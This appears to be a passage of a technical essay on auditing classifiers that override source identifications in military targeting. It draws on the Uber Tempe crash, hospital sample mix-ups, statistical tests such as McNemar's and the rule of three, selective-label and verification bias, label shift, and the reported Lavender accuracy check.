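On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the software gave her.

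| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
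| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, although those positions would have shown it moving steadily across the road. The software then either treated the object as stationary or predicted that it would move as objects with that label usually do, such as along a lane.

The software discarded good evidence about the object's movement, which did not depend on what the object was. It did not override a correct identity, because none of the labels was "pedestrian". The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

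The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before. It limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44.6 miles an hour needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If the software had kept her earlier positions and predicted her path correctly by 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could probably have stopped in time.

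Even at 1.2 seconds, the software waited for a second without braking hard or alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. By then a collision was unavoidable within the braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also faulted how Uber assessed risks and supervised operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, a second system that could have caught the error, while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed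 that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes. An auditor of an air-defence classifier should check for the same fault. Suppose the classifier labels a track "aircraft" when it gives a valid friendly reply, then changes the label to "missile" ten seconds later because the track is descending steeply. If the change clears the track's history, the reply is lost without anyone deciding to reject it. Auditors can look for this by counting label changes on recorded tracks, replaying those tracks with the history kept, and examining any that end with a different label.

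### Blood in the wrong tube

A hospital laboratory identifies a blood sample by the label on its tube and usually can't tell by looking at the blood whether it came from the patient named there. If a nurse puts one patient's label on another's sample, the laboratory can analyze the blood correctly but report the result for the wrong patient. The label plays the same role as a transponder reply or a database entry.

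Software can detect some of these mix-ups by comparing new results with the patient's earlier ones. Laboratories call this a delta check. It works best with measurements that differ between people but change little from day to day in one person, such as the average size of red blood cells. One odd value may not indicate a mix-up, so a classifier can combine the changes in several measurements into a single score. If the score is too high, the laboratory holds back the result and asks for a new sample.

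Test results can also change sharply when the sample does come from the right patient. A transfusion mixes in someone else's blood, and dialysis quickly alters the levels of several substances. False alarms will therefore be concentrated among very sick patients, who are most likely to be harmed by a delayed result. An overall false-alarm rate doesn't show this. Target classifiers may have a similar problem if their false alarms mostly involve damaged aircraft or aircraft making an emergency descent.

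Testing such a classifier requires confirmed mix-ups, and one laboratory may have very few. A practical alternative is to swap results between patients in old records, so that the tester knows which results were swapped. The swaps need to be realistic. A random swap might pair a child with an elderly man, whereas real mix-ups probably happen more often between patients on the same ward, who may have similar illnesses and results. The unswapped records may also contain a few unnoticed real mix-ups, and the test will count the classifier as wrong if it flags them.

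The mix of cases in the test matters even more. Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of mix-ups and wrongly flags 4 per cent of correct samples. In a test set where half of the samples are swapped, about 95 per cent of its alarms are right. But if 1 in 2,000 hospital samples is mislabelled, 100,000 samples include 50 mix-ups. The classifier catches 40 of them and raises almost 4,000 false alarms, so only 1 per cent of its alarms are right. If the laboratory rejects every flagged label, that 1 per cent is the classifier's override precision. To get half of its alarms right without catching fewer mix-ups, the classifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 4 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

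A laboratory may still accept a low share, because a false alarm usually means a second blood sample and some delay. A share of 1 per cent would be intolerable if the alarm led straight to an irreversible action.

The laboratory also needs to estimate how many mix-ups the classifier misses. One check compares the blood group of each new sample with the group on file, but it can't detect a swap between two people with the same group. If 45 per cent of patients are group O, 40 per cent A, 11 per cent B and 4 per cent AB, the chance that two random patients match is 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.11² + 0.04², or about 38 per cent. The check therefore detects only about 62 per cent of random swaps, so a laboratory that finds 31 mismatches should estimate about 50 mix-ups in total.

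Auditors of target classifiers can use both calculations. They should work out the share of alarms that are correct at the error rate expected in service, even if the test used a different mix. When they check identities against a second source, they should also estimate how many errors that source can't reveal. For example, a photograph that shows only an aircraft's size might expose a fighter recorded as an airliner, but not a military transport recorded as one.

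### Where targeting differs

Icing and tired nurses' mistakes are accidental, but an enemy will deliberately try to defeat the check. In the satellite test, T measures only whether the distances agree with one another. An enemy who broadcasts a complete set of false signals, all consistent with the same false position, can therefore shift the receiver's calculated position by kilometres while T stays close to zero. An enemy who controls only some of the signals might make the test reject the genuine ones. Test cases based on natural faults will include few attacks of this kind, so auditors also need testers who know the classifier's rules and try to exploit them.

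Targeting also offers fewer cases to learn from. In the example above, a laboratory that handles 100,000 samples has 50 mix-ups to study. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 campaign. Serious sensor failures are also rare in civil aviation, but airlines fly so many hours that even a very rare flaw eventually appears, and the aircraft often lands with its recorders intact.

A laboratory that doubts the label on a blood sample can draw more blood from the named patient. A missile that destroys an aircraft or a building also destroys some of the evidence of what the target was. If the battery held fire and the aircraft flew away, there may be even less to examine.

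The civil systems also have a safe fallback for undecided cases. The A321's crew could switch off a faulty protection and fly the aircraft themselves, and a receiver can warn its user not to rely on the position. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide and no such fallback. Holding fire would have been right that night, but it would have been fatal if the track had been a missile.

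## Measuring whether overrides do more good than harm

Wrongly overriding or accepting an identification can be fatal, so an auditor has to count both the errors a classifier fixes and the errors it causes. The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether the classifier helps, because 189 overrides could have fixed 189 errors or caused 189 errors.

### Four measures

Suppose a source supplies 10,000 identifications, of which 9,900 are right and 100 are wrong. The classifier corrects 90 of the wrong ones and leaves the other 10 unchanged. It also overrides 99 of the right ones, or 1 per cent.

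| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful override rate | Harmful overrides ÷ cases where the source was right | 99 ÷ 9,900 = 1% |
| Missed correction rate | Missed corrections ÷ cases where the source was wrong | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| Override precision | Justified overrides ÷ all overrides | 90 ÷ 189 = 48% |
| Net change in errors | Harmful overrides − justified overrides | 99 − 90 = 9 more errors |

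The classifier corrected 90 of the source's 100 errors, but it also wrongly overrode 1 per cent of the source's 9,900 correct identifications. This added 99 errors, so the total rose from 100 to 109.

Some overrides replace one wrong identity with another. They are neither harmful overrides nor missed corrections, so auditors should report them separately but still count them in the total number of overrides when calculating precision. If 20 of the 90 corrections had instead produced another wrong identity, precision would have been 37 per cent and there would have been 129 errors.

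Auditors also need a rule for scoring overrides that leave an object as "unknown". The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US military method for scoring shared air pictures, separates "not identified" from "correct" and "incorrect". An auditor can likewise use a separate category for overrides that discard a wrong identity without finding the right one. An override that discards a correct identity is harmful, whatever label replaces it.

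Reports can calculate the same familiar measure with different denominators. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), a test method for counter-drone systems, defines the false alarm rate as the share of all alarms that are false. By that definition, the classifier in the example has a false alarm rate of 52 per cent. A manufacturer who divided the same 99 mistakes by the 9,900 correct identifications would report 1 per cent.

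### What overall accuracy leaves out

The classifier's final labels are 98.91 per cent accurate. That sounds excellent until someone mentions that the source alone was 99 per cent accurate.

A second classifier might correct none of the 100 errors and override nine correct identifications. It would also be 98.91 per cent accurate, although its override precision would be zero and its missed correction rate would be 100 per cent. Accuracy can't distinguish a classifier that overrides often, with mixed results, from one that rarely overrides and is always wrong when it does.

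Accuracy before and after the override gives the net change but not the other three measures. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how little can be recovered from such totals. In an earlier experiment, the language model GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 arithmetic problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own work. It could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, while changing between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

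A net change of zero can mean that overrides changed nothing or that they did equal amounts of good and harm. In one comparison in *After the Fix* (2026), giving an AI agent corrected records of past experience instead of uncorrected ones turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, so the success rate stayed at 45 per cent. In Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), one model's score stayed the same after revision because it kept every answer. Overrides can also spoil many right answers even when the net gain is large. Another model in Zhang's study improved by 25.5 percentage points while overturning 44 of its 230 right answers, or 19 per cent.

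### Why reliable sources are hard to improve

A classifier reduces total errors only if it corrects more identifications than it spoils. If p is the share of the source's identifications that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the classifier corrects, and h the harmful override rate, the condition is:

c > h × p / (1 − p)

Reitich calculates that the multiplier p / (1 − p) is 3 for a source that is right 75 per cent of the time and 19 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. In the 10,000-case example it is 99, so a classifier with a harmful override rate of 1 per cent would have to correct 99 of the 100 errors to break even.

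The same classifier would do very well with a less accurate source. If 1,000 of the 10,000 identifications were wrong, it would correct 900 errors and introduce 90 new ones, cutting the total from 1,000 to 190. A classifier that improves a neglected target database could therefore do harm if it were also applied to a more accurate source, such as encrypted IFF replies.

Reitich found a similar contrast in experiments with two language models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Llama solved 84 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems by itself, and Mistral solved 35 per cent. After seeing Mistral's worked solutions, Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but replaced 114 right answers with wrong ones. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and replaced 10 right ones. Part of the difference came from the models' starting accuracy, but Llama also replaced a much larger share of its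 right answers, 27 per cent compared with Mistral's 6 per cent.

### Could the difference be chance?

An increase of nine errors in 10,000 cases might be due to chance. To check, an auditor compares the source's results with and without the classifier on the same cases. Quinn McNemar introduced a test for paired results like these in 1947, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes how to use it to compare classifiers.

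McNemar's test uses only the cases in which one system is right and the other wrong. Here there are 189, made up of 90 that the classifier fixed and 99 that it spoiled. If the classifier had no effect on the total, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the usual approximation:

z = (99 − 90) / √(99 + 90) ≈ 0.65

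A gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. The test therefore provides no evidence that the classifier raises or lowers the total number of errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18 fewer errors per 10,000 cases to about 36 more. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the counts would be 900 and 990, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

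The choice between versions of McNemar's test matters when few cases change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact version is too cautious and recommended alternatives, including mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Suppose a classifier fixes seven cases and spoils one. The exact version gives such an uneven result a probability of 7 per cent and mid-p gives it 4 per cent, on either side of the customary 5 per cent limit. The auditor should choose the version before seeing the results.

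A classifier can do harm even when the test result is not significant. This one replaced 99 correct identifications with wrong ones, and McNemar's test gives each of these errors no more weight than a missed correction.

### Adding costs

Suppose a harmful override costs ten times as much as a missed correction. Each justified override then saves 1 unit, and each harmful one costs 10. If P is the override precision, overriding is worthwhile only if:

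P × 1 > (1 − P) × 10

If a harmful override does k times as much harm as a helpful one does good, overrides do more good than harm only when their precision P, the share that are helpful, exceeds k / (k + 1). When k is 10, P must exceed 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

In the 10,000-case example, using the source alone results in 100 units of harm. With the classifier, the 10 missed corrections add 10 units and the 99 harmful overrides add 990, so the total is 1,000, ten times as much, even though the classifier seemed to change very little. With 90 corrections, the classifier reduces total harm only if it makes fewer than nine harmful overrides.

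A classifier has to beat the threshold in a test, because a result that only matches it might be luck. At most 10 of 189 overrides can be harmful if the test is to establish, at the 5 per cent level, that precision exceeds 10/11.

A classifier with good average precision can also make a group of overrides that does more harm than good. Suppose 800 overrides have a precision of 99 per cent and another 200 have a precision of 60 per cent. The average is just over 91 per cent, so the classifier passes. But in the weaker group, the 120 correct overrides prevent 120 units of harm and the 80 wrong ones cause 800, so the operators would do better to disable that group and keep the rest.

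The factor of ten is a judgement for commanders, and it may differ between overrides toward engagement and overrides away from it. In *Comparison of Classification Algorithms on MSTAR Data Using Risk-Based Empirical Statistics*, Wagenman, Thorsen and colleagues (2009) criticised comparing target classifiers without accounting for both how harmful each kind of error is and how common each kind of object is. They instead scored classifiers by expected loss, which NATO's identification process uses to choose a label.

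In a test on radar images of seven kinds of vehicle and a dummy target, the best classifier settings were the same whether every mistake carried a penalty of 1 or most mistakes involving the dummy carried a penalty of 3 or 5. The choice of settings may therefore be less sensitive to the exact penalties than one might fear, although this was a single small demonstration. An auditor can check this by repeating the calculation with several plausible penalty ratios.

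### Separate results for separate groups

Suppose 60 of the 189 overrides made an attack more likely, and 15 of those were justified. The other 129 made an attack less likely, and 75 of those were justified. Override precision is then 25 per cent for the first group and 58 per cent for the second, so the overall figure of 48 per cent is inaccurate for both. Auditors need separate results for each direction, partly because mistaken overrides have different consequences in each.

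Auditors also need results for each source. The break-even condition depends on how often that source is right, and adding a source can change how the classifier treats the others. When Reitich had a language model revise 357 computer programs that already worked, the model broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when it also received material from another model. An auditor's measured error rates may therefore no longer hold after someone connects a new data feed.

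Results by object class show whether the classifier fails on a rare class. If only 20 of the 9,900 correct identifications were for helicopters, the classifier could override all 20 and still have an overall harmful override rate of 1 per cent. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force scores friendly, hostile and neutral objects separately as well as together. *Track-to-truth metrics*, part of the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, calculates several of the Task Force's identification measures. These measures score the displayed label, so an auditor also has to compare that label with the identification each source supplied to find the overrides.

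Auditors can tell whether operating conditions such as weather, jamming, heavy traffic or a lost data link affect overrides only by separating the results for each condition. The conditions don't always matter. In *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested a diagnostic system on clean, dim and blurred images, the standard method corrected about 45 to 46 per cent of wrong predictions in all three conditions and made 11 to 12 per cent of right ones wrong.

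Combined rates can also predict poorly when the mix of groups changes. Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. When the mix stayed the same, one pair of rates for all levels predicted the final accuracy with an average error of about 0.8 percentage points. When the new set contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 when each level had its own rates.

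Splitting the overrides by two directions, four sources, five object classes and three conditions makes 120 groups, with fewer than two overrides per group on average in the example. An auditor who searches all 120 for a significant result will probably find several by chance. It is better to decide beforehand which groups matter most, such as overrides of valid friendly replies toward engagement, and collect enough cases of those.

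### When no harmful overrides occur

A good classifier may make no harmful overrides during a test. Suppose the test has n independent cases in which the source was right. If the true harmful override rate is h, the chance of seeing none is (1 − h)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when h is about 3/n, so the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for h is about 3/n.

Showing that the rate of harmful overrides is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none of them produces a harmful override, and about 47,000 if one does. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a classifier with one chance per sortie to make a harmful override would make about four in the 41,000 coalition sorties that the Defense Science Board counted in Iraq.

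Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial produces no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials involved an aircraft in an emergency descent, the upper limit for emergency descents is 1 per cent, a hundred times the overall limit.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. An auditor whose methods would detect only half of all harmful overrides has to double the limit from 3/n to 6/n. A buyer may want more than 95 per cent confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99 per cent, the limit is about 4.6/n, so showing that the rate of harmful overrides is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000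 trials with no harmful override detected.

### Repeated looks at one track

A radar that updates every four seconds looks at an aircraft 150 times in ten minutes, so 200 ten-minute tracks provide 30,000 looks. These are not 30,000 independent trials. If the classifier mistakes an aircraft for a missile because of its steady descent, it will probably make the same mistake four seconds later, and if it gets the first look right, it will probably get the next one right too.

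Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a quantity called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of looks per track, and ρ measures how alike the results within a track are, from 0 for independent looks to 1 for identical results. With 150 looks per track and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is about 16, so 30,000 looks are worth about 1,900 independent ones. If ρ is 1, the 30,000 looks are worth 200, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent instead of 1 in 10,000.

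If no harmful overrides occurred in the test, the auditor can't estimate ρ for them, because there is no variation to measure. The cautious choice is to count each track once. Even tracks may not be independent if they share a fault, such as wrong IFF codes loaded for the whole day, and the day may then be the right unit.

The same problem affects McNemar's test. If most of the 99 harmful overrides came from three aircraft, treating them as 99 independent results would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. One remedy is to resample whole tracks at random many times, recalculate the net change each time and see how much it varies.

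Reports should also give the harmful override rate per track, because the same rate per look can affect very different numbers of tracks. Suppose the classifier looks at each track every four seconds and wrongly overrides 1 in 10,000 looks. If the mistakes always affect whole tracks, 1 track in 10,000 is affected. If they are scattered at random, about 1.5 per cent of ten-minute tracks will have at least one. A wrong label may be harmless if the next look corrects it, so the auditor should count tracks on which the wrong label lasted long enough for someone to act on it.

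A brief misidentification may barely affect a score averaged over time. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force weights its scores by how long each object is in view. A friendly aircraft labelled hostile for one minute of a two-hour flight would still be labelled correctly 99.2 per cent of the time, although a crew could fire on it during that minute.

### Calibration and changing base rates

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label. Operators could allow an override only when its score is above the threshold at which overrides do more good than harm. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 91 per cent are right 91 per cent of the time.

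Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. In the 10,000-case example, a classifier that gave every identification a 1 per cent chance of being wrong would be perfectly calibrated but would never find an error. For choosing when to override, calibration matters most near the threshold, according to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025). An auditor could check what share of the overrides with scores around 91 per cent were right. With 100 independent overrides, that share would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

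An auditor also needs to know which of a classifier's probabilities are calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes classifiers calibrated for every class from those calibrated only for the label they rank highest. A classifier of the second kind might correctly give "missile" 90 per cent but divide the other 10 per cent wrongly between "friendly aircraft" and "airliner". The auditor then can't rely on the probability the classifier gives for the identity it rejected.

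Scores that were calibrated in testing can become misleading when the mix of objects changes. Suppose developers fitted the scores to test data in which half the objects were hostile. A score of 95 per cent for "hostile" means odds of 19 to 1. If only 1 object in 100 is hostile in service, there are 99 friendly objects for each hostile one instead of one, and the odds fall to 19 to 99, or 16 per cent. The correction is:

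odds in service = odds in testing × (hostile-to-friendly ratio in service ÷ ratio in testing)

| Hostile objects in service | True probability behind a 95% score | True probability behind a 99.9% score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in testing | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 50% |

If a harmful override is ten times as bad as a missed correction, a score of 95 per cent justifies an override toward engagement only when the mix of hostile and non-hostile objects matches the one the developers tested. Scores can also be too low. A classifier fitted to peacetime traffic, in which 1 object in 1,000 is hostile, might give an attacker a score of 2 per cent during a raid in which half the objects are hostile. The true probability would be about 95 per cent.

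The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of classifiers, won't reveal this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen friendly one. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains that the AUC stays the same when only the mix of hostile and friendly objects changes, so a classifier can have an excellent AUC and badly misleading scores. But if the AUC changes in service by more than chance variation would explain, something other than the mix has changed.

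The correction assumes that hostile and friendly objects each look the same to the classifier as they did in testing, which is no longer true if an enemy starts flying like an airliner. It also assumes that the scores were calibrated to begin with. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar said that modern neural networks' scores are not, but found that calibrating them first and then adjusting for the new mix worked well (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2019).

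The correction still requires knowing the new mix of objects. Software can estimate this mix from the classifier's scores in service, without the objects' true identities. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which correcting with estimated proportions worked almost as well as correcting with the true ones. But the estimates need time and many objects, and a missile attack may change the mix within minutes.

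Wagenman and colleagues dealt with this uncertainty by testing each setting on four randomly drawn mixes. They chose the settings with the lowest sum of typical cost and variation in cost, so a classifier with a slightly higher typical cost could be chosen if its results were steadier. An auditor can similarly recalculate override precision for every mix the unit might plausibly face. If precision stays above 91 per cent only when at least 1 object in 50 is hostile, the operators need to know that before they use the classifier near a busy friendly air base.

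## Establishing what the target really was

All these measures depend on knowing what each object really was. Auditors often have to work this out months later from whatever evidence survives, which makes it the hardest part of most audits.

### Missing and circular evidence

Auditors are likely to hear about a larger share of the harmful overrides that lead a battery to fire than of those that lead it to hold fire. After a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators examine the wreckage and question the crew who fired. If the classifier mistakes an attacker for an airliner and the battery holds fire, nobody investigates unless someone traces later damage to that attacker.

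Official reports of an attack can also be wrong. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that an airstrike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that AFRICOM admitted a year later to killing two civilians, a woman and a child. An auditor who closed the case in 2018 would have recorded all five people as correctly identified.

Some cases stay unresolved. AFRICOM confirmed that it carried out strikes near Jamaame, also in Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025, and The Guardian (2026) described explosions in the town shortly after 9 a.m. on the 15th. But AFRICOM concluded that the evidence linking its strikes to 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths did not meet its "more likely than not" standard. *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, a UA.News article relaying Al Jazeera, reports that AFRICOM did not specify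 whether it had interviewed witnesses. A UN-led network recorded 12 civilian deaths there, but dated them between 16 and 18 November and attributed them to a mixture of airstrikes and ground fighting. An auditor should score such a case as undetermined, because a lack of proof of civilian harm doesn't show that the target was correctly identified.

Even when the facts of a death are clear, nobody may know whether a classifier played any part. In February 2024, a US strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student standing a few metres away. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes. A spokesperson later told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, first that nothing indicated any use of AI, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether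 this strike was among those the officer had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that the hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments the group has reviewed have not so far examined the technology used to select targets.

Reviewers may also rely on the record in dispute. Suppose a classifier overrides a database entry that lists a building as a barracks. A reviewer who looks the building up in the same database, or in a target folder copied from it, will always find that the database was right, so every override will look harmful. If the reviewer relies on the classifier's annotated picture instead, every override will look correct.

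### Selective labels

Statisticians call data selectively labelled when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant before trial. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

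One remedy is to weight the investigated cases so that they also represent the uninvestigated ones. Suppose a classifier made 500 overrides and investigators concentrated on those that led to an attack.

| | Overrides | Investigated | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack followed | 100 | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| No attack followed | 400 | 10 | 3 | 120 |

Of the 90 investigated overrides, 11 (12 per cent) were harmful. The weighted estimate is 130 harmful overrides out of 500, or 26 per cent. But 120 of those 130 are extrapolated from ten investigations, three of which found a harmful override. That result is compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

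The weighting also depends on two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses to obtain a single estimate. First, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether someone observed the outcome must be unrelated to what the outcome was. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed.

Both assumptions can easily fail in targeting. A crew might hold fire because of a radio call that no log recorded, and the spared objects would then differ from the attacked ones in a way the auditor can't see. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that people find easiest to rule out never enter the labelled data. For example, a crew that always recognises a certain kind of airliner will never shoot one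 down, so shootdown investigations won't show how the classifier treats it.

Without these assumptions, the auditor can give only upper and lower limits for the share of overrides that were harmful. The table includes 410 overrides that nobody investigated. The overall share is 2 per cent if none of them was harmful and 84 per cent if all were. Investigating a random sample of the objects that nobody attacked would narrow this range, but it has to start while landing records and radar recordings still exist.

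### Verification bias

Doctors have a similar problem when a test result determines who gets the definitive examination. They recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* opens with this example.

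An override is like a positive result on a test for errors in the source's identifications. Auditors tend to check overrides more often than agreements. Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 identifications, they check all 189 overrides (90 justified and 99 harmful) but only a random tenth (981) of the other 9,811 cases, and find one of the 10 missed corrections.

| | Checked cases only | After correction |
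|---|---|---|
| Harmful override rate | 99 ÷ 1,079 = 9.2% | 99 ÷ 9,900 = 1% |
| Missed correction rate | 1 ÷ 91 = 1.1% | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |

If only the checked cases are counted, the classifier looks nine times as harmful as it is and much better at catching errors than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medicine, where checking only positive results makes a test seem to miss fewer sick patients and raise more false alarms than it does.

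The second column uses a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It applies the proportions found among the checked cases to the unchecked ones, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. One error in 981 checked agreements implies about ten errors in all 9,811. The method assumes that checked and unchecked agreements are alike, so it works when auditors choose which agreements to check at random, but not when they choose the suspicious ones.

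The estimated rate of missed corrections is also unreliable when auditors find few of them, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* warns. In this example, auditors would find none about 35 per cent of the time and estimate a rate of zero. If they found two, they would estimate 18 per cent. Finding one is compatible with 1 to 53 missed corrections, or a rate between 1 and 37 per cent.

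Bias also arises when every case is checked but some checks are weaker than others. The PIOPED study of blood clots in the lung compared a scan with angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers took the lack of later evidence of a clot to mean there had been none. An auditor does much the same if they examine the wreckage of attacked aircraft but treat spared aircraft as harmless because nobody complained. An enemy reconnaissance aircraft that left unnoticed would then count as correctly spared.

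### Checking only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, an auditor investigates only the cases in which the source and the classifier disagree, and assumes that both are right whenever they agree. Auditors may do this because checking agreements can seem a waste of time.

Suppose the classifier and the source identify the same 1,000 objects and disagree on 50. The classifier is wrong about 15 of those, and the source is wrong about the other 35. They agree on the remaining 950, but both are wrong about 30 of them.

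| | Checking disagreements only | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Source's accuracy | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Override precision | 70% | 70% |
| Missed corrections | 0 | 30 |

If every disagreement led to an override, the method gives the correct override precision, and it also gives the correct net reduction of 20 errors because the 30 shared errors affect both systems equally. An auditor can therefore use it to tell whether the classifier improves on the source, but not to find missed corrections. A classifier that also mistook the Minab school for a naval building would have agreed with the outdated record, so the auditor would not have checked that case.

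A random check of 100 agreements would find, on average, about three of the shared errors. Scaling that up to 950 agreements gives about 28 errors, which puts the classifier's accuracy at 95.7 per cent, close to the true figure. However, three errors in 100 is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 90 to 98 per cent, and there is a 4 per cent chance of finding no errors. Checking 300 agreements would narrow the range to roughly 93 to 97 per cent.

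### Estimating accuracy without the truth

Sometimes nobody can establish what any of the objects were. Auditors can then try latent-class estimation, which infers how accurate the source and the classifier are from their pattern of agreement alone. The best-known version is named after Hui and Walter, who described it in 1980.

Suppose both systems label sites as military or civilian in two regions, one of which has a larger share of military sites. Each region gives four counts, for sites that both systems label military, that only the source does, that only the classifier does, and that neither does. The four add up to a known total, so each region supplies three independent numbers and the two together supply six. There are also six unknowns:

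- each system's error rate on military sites (two unknowns)
- each system's error rate on civilian sites (two unknowns)
- the share of military sites in each region (two unknowns)

Software then finds the values that reproduce the counts. A second solution, with military and civilian swapped, fits equally well, so the auditor has to reject it on other grounds.

The method assumes that each system has the same error rates in both regions. It also assumes that, among sites of the same true kind, an error by one system doesn't make an error by the other more likely. The second assumption is especially doubtful for old target records.

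For example, suppose the first region has 500 military and 500 civilian sites, and the second has 100 military and 900 civilian sites. Both systems recognise every military site. One civilian site in ten is a school or clinic in a former barracks, and both systems label all of these as military. Each system also mislabels a tenth of the other civilian sites, independently of the other system. Each therefore mislabels 19 per cent of civilian sites.

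The Hui-Walter method estimates 10 per cent. It also estimates 550 and 190 military sites instead of 500 and 100, because it counts the schools and clinics that both systems got wrong as military sites. These estimates fit the counts perfectly, but no data are left to test them because all six numbers are used to estimate six unknowns. If the classifier simply copied the source, the two would never disagree, and the method could estimate an error rate of zero for both.

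Adding a third source with different weaknesses helps. For example, an audit that uses a database and satellite pictures could add interviews with local people. Some models allow for shared errors, but they need more data or further assumptions. Latent-class estimates are probably best used as a cross-check on a smaller sample in which somebody has established the truth.

### The Lavender sample check

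One of the few reported wartime accuracy checks of a targeting system was of Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as a tool that rates people by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups so that the military can label them as targets. The reported check measured the accuracy of those labels, not of overrides.

The accuracy figure comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that cites unnamed sources. According to the passage, which iSideWith reproduces, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by the system and found it 90 per cent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army authorised sweeping use of the system about two weeks into the war. Ynetnews gives the same figure and also attributes it to "the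 sources", so it is probably repeating the investigation rather than confirming it.

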